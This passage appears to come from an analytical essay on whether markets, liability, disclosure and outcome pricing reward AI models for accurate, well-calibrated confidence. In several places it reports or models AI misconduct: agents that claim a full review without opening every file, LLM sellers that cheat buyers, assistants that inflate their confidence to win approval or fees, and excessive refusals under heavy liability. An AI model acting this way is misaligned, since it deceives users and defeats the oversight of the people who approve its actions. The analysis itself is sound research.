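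The effect of competition may also depend on whether customers choose one rival over another or buy from several. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro contrast their ratings model with their earlier model of banks that advise customers about the banks' own products. In the earlier model, competition always reduced overselling because each bank needed to distinguish its products from the others'. In the ratings model, an issuer can buy ratings from both agencies.

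### Where AI assistants fit

AI companies sell to several kinds of buyer, whose positions resemble different older markets.

| AI market | Who pays | Who chooses | When the truth is known | Can the buyer shop for a pleasing answer? | Closest older market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Users, advertisers or the developer itself | The user | At once for some questions, never for others | Yes, by asking again or asking another assistant | News |
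| Business software | The employer | Often a manager who won't use it much | After weeks or months, if the firm measures results | Yes, especially if the output is meant to persuade outsiders | Analysts, or ratings if outsiders rely on the output |
| Coding agents | The developer or employer | Often the developer | Within minutes for failed tests, much later for hidden faults | Less easily, if the code has to run | Weather forecasts |

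In consumer chat, the person who relies on the answer also chooses the assistant, so the conflict of interest behind credit ratings is mostly absent. The greater risk, as with news, is that the assistant will agree with whatever the user already believes. The user can also shop among assistants for a favorable answer, as the issuer of a bad bond shops among rating agencies, though he misleads himself rather than investors. If each of three assistants wrongly approves a bad business plan 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, a user who asks all three has a 49% chance of getting at least one approval.

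Analysts publish forecasts for the same company and year, so one who dissents can embarrass the rest. Conversations with an AI assistant are private, so competing companies don't know what it told the user. A rival assistant could correct it, but only if the user consults the rival too. The check that seems to have kept analysts honest is therefore weaker for assistants.

Business software is harder to classify because buyers' interests vary. A firm that uses an assistant to forecast its own sales can lose money on a bad forecast, much as an investor can. A contractor that has an AI reviewer check its code and shows the report to a client is in the position of a bond issuer, because it can try several reviewers and show the client only the most favourable report. More competition among reviewers would give the contractor more reports to choose from, and the companies selling the reviewers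 would have a reason to make them lenient.

Fixed rules cause another problem in the ratings market. Some regulations and contracts allow investors to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so inflated grades let them buy riskier bonds than the rules are meant to allow, even if experienced traders know about the inflation. A firm would have the same problem if it let an assistant act without approval whenever it stated at least 90% confidence. That rule would always let assistant B act without approval but never assistant A, although both are right 70% of the time.

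Coding agents offer the best conditions for competition to punish overclaiming, because a developer can often test the work within minutes. If B reports 95% confidence but succeeds at 70% of its tasks, the gap reaches twice its standard error after about 14 recorded tasks, far fewer than the 36 forecasts in the weather example. But someone still has to keep the record, and tests catch only some failures, since the agent that pushed its work to the wrong branch had passed 225 tests.

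The older evidence also concerns somewhat different faults. Analysts and rating agencies were too favourable toward companies, which isn't the same as being too sure of their own judgement. An analyst who raises a forecast by 13 cents, for example, may be no more confident in it than before. Only the weather studies measured calibration directly, and they didn't measure competition.

The number of AI products does not necessarily measure competition the way the number of analysts does, because many applications run on models from the same few developers and may make the same errors. Getting the same answer from three applications built on one model is, for most purposes, like hearing it from one analyst.

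## Rules that could make accuracy pay

Someone who takes a car to a garage often can't tell, even afterwards, whether it needed the repair they paid for. Economists call this kind of service a credence good. Many AI answers are credence goods too. A user soon finds out whether code runs, but may never learn whether a contract clause was sound or a summary left out an important page.

A garage can cheat in three ways. It can do too little, as an assistant does when it guesses an answer it should have checked. It can do unnecessary work, which for an AI company might mean selling an hour of computation on a simple question. Or it can charge for work it never did, as the agents did when they reported a full review without opening every file.

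### Four rules in one experiment

In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), 936 students traded in a market of this kind for 16 rounds. Each buyer had either a minor or a serious problem, with equal chances, and didn't know which. Solving it was worth 10 points. The seller learned which it was and chose between a cheap treatment, which cost 2 points and fixed only minor problems, and a thorough one, which cost 6 points and fixed both. Buyers who stayed out of the market received 1.6 points.

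The researchers varied four conditions. Liability required sellers to solve the buyer's problem. Verifiability let buyers see which treatment they had received, so sellers had to charge the matching price. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them see four sellers' prices before choosing one.

| What the researchers added | Buyers who traded | Serious problems that got the cheap treatment | Share of possible gains from trade achieved |
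|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | None | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | None | 92% |

Competition cut the average price from 7.1 points to 5.4 and attracted more buyers, but it didn't make sellers more honest. Buyers in the competitive market earned 1.2 points on average, less than if they had stayed out. When sellers were liable, competition raised buyers' average earnings from 2.1 points to 4.6.

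Theory had predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability. A seller could win trust by charging, for example, 3 points for the cheap treatment and 7 for the thorough one, so that both earned the same profit and the seller had no reason to choose the wrong one. Without competition or reputation, sellers posted such prices only about 4% of the time. Showing users how many sources an assistant searched may work less well than expected for a similar reason, since users still don't know how many the question required.

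Reputation did little, probably because buyers with a minor problem can't tell that they got the cheap treatment. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which buyers always discovered cheating and both reputation and competition had large effects.

The result for liability is a best case because the experiment's rules made it impossible to leave a problem unsolved, whereas real liability applies only after someone has proved a failure. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court must be able to verify the outcome, which may also depend on what the customer did. The sellers in their experiment diagnosed every problem perfectly, but Assistant A is honest and still wrong three times in ten. Because it gives 70% confidence every time, it could avoid all failures only by declining every question.

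### The same market with AI sellers

Liability also worked when an AI system set the prices and chose the treatments. In an experiment by Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, people bought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model with instructions to maximise the seller's earnings. With no rule in place, 44% of buyers approached an AI seller, compared with 66% who approached human sellers in a parallel market. The market produced 37% of the maximum possible income with AI sellers and 61% with human ones. Under liability, 78% of buyers approached a seller in both markets, and both produced 84%. (This measure includes what buyers get by staying out, so it isn't comparable with the 2011 figures.)

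AI sellers still charged a lot under the liability rule, taking about 62% of the income, compared with about 34% for human sellers.

Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. Many told it to maximise their own earnings, and many others told it to maximise the total earnings of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the objective, a true disclosure simple enough to understand in one sentence, the sellers who had chosen total earnings took business from everyone else, and the market did better than the all-human one. That advantage disappeared when the objective was hidden.

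In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both the buyers and the sellers in the market for 16 rounds. With competition but no other rule, sellers with no stated objective chose the cheap treatment for 99.8% of serious problems. Telling sellers to care only about fairness reduced this to 1.7%. The AI buyers mostly looked for low prices and kept returning to sellers who cheated them. Sellers who had any customers served about three of the four buyers on average, twice as many as in the human market.

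Letting the AI buyers recognise sellers raised the market's total income by more than a third when sellers had no stated objective, but lowered it by about a third when sellers were told to maximise their own earnings. Liability brought every buyer into Erlei and Meub's single-round markets, but they didn't test it over repeated rounds.

### When silence gives a seller away

A regulator might not need to force developers to disclose how accurate their assistants are. Suppose three developers' assistants overstate their accuracy by 5, 15 and 25 percentage points, and each developer can publish an honest audit. If none does, buyers assume each assistant overstates by the average, 15 points. The developer whose assistant overstates by 5 points then gains by publishing. Buyers now expect an average of 20 points from the other two, so the developer at 15 publishes too. Buyers can then infer that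 the last assistant overstates by 25 points, even if its developer publishes nothing.

Grossman and Milgrom each worked out this argument in 1981. It can fail if publishing is expensive. If an audit costs as much as a developer would gain from looking 7 points better, the best of the three still publishes, because it gains 10 points. The second-best would gain only 5, so it doesn't publish, and buyers can't tell it from the worst.

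The argument also assumes that buyers understand the audit. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) cites work by Fishman and Hagerty showing that voluntary disclosure may fail when some customers don't understand what is disclosed, and that mandatory disclosure can then help. It also cites Board's result that competition can weaken the incentive to disclose.

Their own model has two AI providers, each of which can offer a basic assistant or a more reliable one. The reliable one costs more to develop and run, and it answers more slowly. Its provider can buy a truthful certificate, but only a share *λ* of users understand it. If reliability is worth *v* to a user and the delay reduces that value by *ℓ*, users on average see an advantage of *λv* − *ℓ*. The true advantage is *v* − *ℓ*, because users who can't read the certificate also benefit from fewer errors.

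Suppose reliability is worth 1, the delay and the extra running cost each subtract 0.1, and one user in five understands the certificate. Users then see an average benefit of 0.2, which the delay and running cost cancel exactly. The developer would earn no more than with the basic model, so it won't spend anything on development. Yet the reliable model would serve half the market and make each of its users 0.8 better off after subtracting the delay and running cost, or 0.4 averaged over all users. Developing it would be worthwhile at any cost below 0.4 per user, but no provider would do it. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

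If everyone understood the certificate, a developer would spend up to 0.30 per user on reliability, in a market where two identical basic models would sell for 1 each. Liability would encourage such spending even if users got no better at recognising reliability. If errors cost the provider of a basic model an extra 0.3 per user in compensation, a rival would spend about 0.10 on reliability, even though only one user in five could recognise it. Zhang and colleagues warn that heavy liability could also make assistants refuse too many requests.

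The model is about error rates. Calibration would probably be harder to sell, because most people know what "wrong 5% of the time" means but would need a calibration error of 0.05 explained to them. *λ* is therefore likely to be smaller for calibration.

### What a calibration report can hide

Even users who understand the figures could misjudge an assistant. A certificate for calibration alone would give assistant A a perfect mark, although it states 70% confidence in every answer and so gives users no way to tell which ones to check.

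A seller can also choose the test questions. Michael and colleagues tested models on people's ages at death. The models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but only 9.6% of their answers were right. On an easier version, their average confidence was 80.5% and 92.0% of their answers were right. A seller that took 32% of its questions from the hard version and the rest from the easy one could truthfully report average confidence of 66% and accuracy of 66%. A report that grouped answers by stated confidence would expose the mismatches, but a single headline figure wouldn't.

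Even a fairly chosen test may make a product look more accurate than its users will find it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge whose longer spans are less safe. If one span is 2 metres and the other is 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the longer span, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that tests each span once therefore understates the risk. In the full model, where the supports stand at random points, users' average error is twice what such a benchmark measures.

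### Who would pay for calibration

Gans also calculates the value of knowing which answers to trust. His index *R* is the error a user can tolerate divided by the AI's average error. A user who can't tell good answers from bad gains 1 − 1/*R* on average by relying on all of them, where a perfect answer is worth 1. A user who sees each answer's expected error can ignore the ones that would do more harm than good. The table gives values calculated from his formulas.

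| *R* | Gain from relying on every answer | Gain from relying only on good enough answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

The difference shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable, because fewer answers are worth avoiding. The first row overstates the benefit, because someone who expected to lose 1.00 wouldn't use the AI at all. For that user, knowing which answers to trust is worth 0.18. Measured this way, the benefit is greatest at *R* = 1, where the user is undecided about relying on the AI.

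If better models raise *R* from 1 to 3 for casual users, a developer loses nearly all the commercial reward for telling them how reliable each answer is. The reward remains where the stakes are higher, because a lawyer who can tolerate a third as much error as a casual user faces an *R* of 1 with the same model. So law firms and hospitals may pay for accurate warnings about unreliable answers long after casual users have stopped caring about them. But they would need more than assistant A offers, because Gans's informed user knows the expected error of each answer.

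### Paying only for success

A buyer who can't judge a seller's claims can make the seller cover the loss if those claims are false. The agent in the Confidence Game gained by bluffing because it earned a fee for every attempt. The table compares that fee with two other contracts, for a task worth $10 to the user. All three pay the agent $1 on average for an easy task.

| Contract | Agent's average earnings on an easy task (85% chance) | On a hard task (15% chance) |
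|---|---|---|
| $1.00 per attempt | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $1.18 per success | $1.00 | $0.18 |
| $1.60 per success, with $2.40 owed for each failure | $1.00 | −$1.80 |

Payment per success makes bluffing less profitable, but the agent still gains by attempting hard tasks unless computing costs it more than 18 cents per attempt. Under the third contract, the agent does better to decline those tasks. The contract works like benchmark penalties for wrong answers, except that the penalty is money paid to the user.

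Some companies already sell AI by result. In 2023, Intercom, which makes customer-service software, set a price of 99 cents for each conversation its Fin assistant resolves, and its rival Zendesk announced outcome-based pricing in 2024. The effect of this pricing depends on what counts as a result. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help.

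Suppose two support assistants each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions, and each earns $0.99 for every question counted as resolved. The first passes the other 30 questions to a human and earns $69.30. The second gives confident wrong answers to those 30, and 20 of the customers believe them, so it earns $89.10. The price was meant to reward success, but the second assistant earns $19.80 more by misleading people. The employer could prevent this by checking a sample of conversations a week later, but only if it wanted to know about the errors and was willing to pay for the checks.

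Refunding a 99-cent fee also does little for a customer who missed a flight because of a wrong answer. Insurance can cover larger losses. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (Financial Times, 2025) describes a policy from insurers at Lloyd's of London and the start-up Armilla that could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from an initial 95% to 85%. Insurers have good reason to measure the initial accuracy carefully because their own money is at risk.

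Such a policy covers a drop in accuracy, so it would treat assistants A and B alike. A warranty could distinguish them by paying the user more after a confident error. If it paid $100 times the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, A's developer would owe $21 per answer on average and B's would owe $27.25. (The developers would presumably include these payments in the price.) B's exaggeration would cost its developer an average of $6.25 per answer, and the developer would still allow it if saying "95%" brought in more than that in extra business.

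### Advisers who need approval

That last problem is the subject of Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. They consider an agent that states its confidence and then needs approval to act. It loses money if its stated confidence is inaccurate, but it earns the reward for the task only if the supervisor approves. Its average payoff is

−*w*(*r* − *p*)² + (chance of approval at *r*) × (value of the task to the agent)

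where *p* is its true chance of success, *r* is the chance it states, and *w* sets the size of the penalty. Without the second term, honesty is best.

Suppose the supervisor approves any task that the agent gives at least a 90% chance of success, and *w* is $100. An agent with a 70% chance of success loses $4 by saying "90%", so it will exaggerate if approval is worth more than $4 to it. If approval is worth $9, it will say "90%" whenever its true chance is between 60% and 90%. To keep the exaggeration within three percentage points, the supervisor would have to raise *w* to $10,000.

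Lovén and colleagues prove that, when some tasks are beyond an agent's reliable ability, it can't fully achieve all three of these goals: choosing the most useful action, reporting its confidence accurately and acting without asking permission. It can achieve any two. An agent that gives up accurate reporting inflates its confidence, one that gives up independence asks first, and one that gives up usefulness sticks to safe tasks. A more gradual approval rule doesn't solve the problem, because the agent has a reason to exaggerate whenever stating higher confidence makes approval more likely.

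One remedy Lovén and colleagues propose is to separate the roles, so that the system that states the confidence gains nothing from approval. A hospital could have one company's model recommend a procedure and pay another company a fixed fee, adjusted for accuracy, to estimate its chance of success. That works only while the second company doesn't also hope to sell procedures to the hospital. They also cite a related result by Chen and colleagues (2014), in which honest reporting requires the decision maker to commit to choosing at random some of the time and to adjust the scores to match, but few hospitals would agree to choose procedures that way.

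### What a company says and what its product says

Advertising law covers what a company claims about its product. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was 53% accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss. The FTC's order bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence.

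DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's 2024 complaint alleged that the company never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

If assistant B's developer advertised it as 95% accurate, the Workado case would be a close precedent. But if the developer truthfully advertised 70% accuracy and the assistant still told users it was 95% sure of each answer, neither case would settle whether those thousands of claims count as the company's own.

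In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim over an accusation fabricated by ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT had warned the user that it could be wrong. The two cases involved different law in different countries, but *Walters* suggests that a general warning can protect a developer. Developers can easily attach such a warning to every answer, but it doesn't help users tell which answers are accurate.

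The FTC has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about possible violations of consumer protection law, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Overconfident answers could in principle count as a deceptive practice, but none of those topics concerns them directly.

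Illinois will become the first US state to require large developers of frontier AI to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Similar laws in California and New York cover published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. An auditor under a law like Illinois's would probably examine calibration only if the developer had made promises about it in its own framework.

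A law could encourage calibration by tying liability to stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing liability for providers that pass certification, and a legislature could similarly reduce it for errors that an assistant had marked as doubtful. But if full liability began at 90% confidence, developers would train their assistants to say 89%. If liability rose gradually with confidence but applied only to errors, developers would have reason to make their assistants sound doubtful about everything. The squared-gap warranty avoids this because it also makes developers pay for needless doubt. A developer whose assistant gives a correct answer with 70% confidence still owes the user $9.
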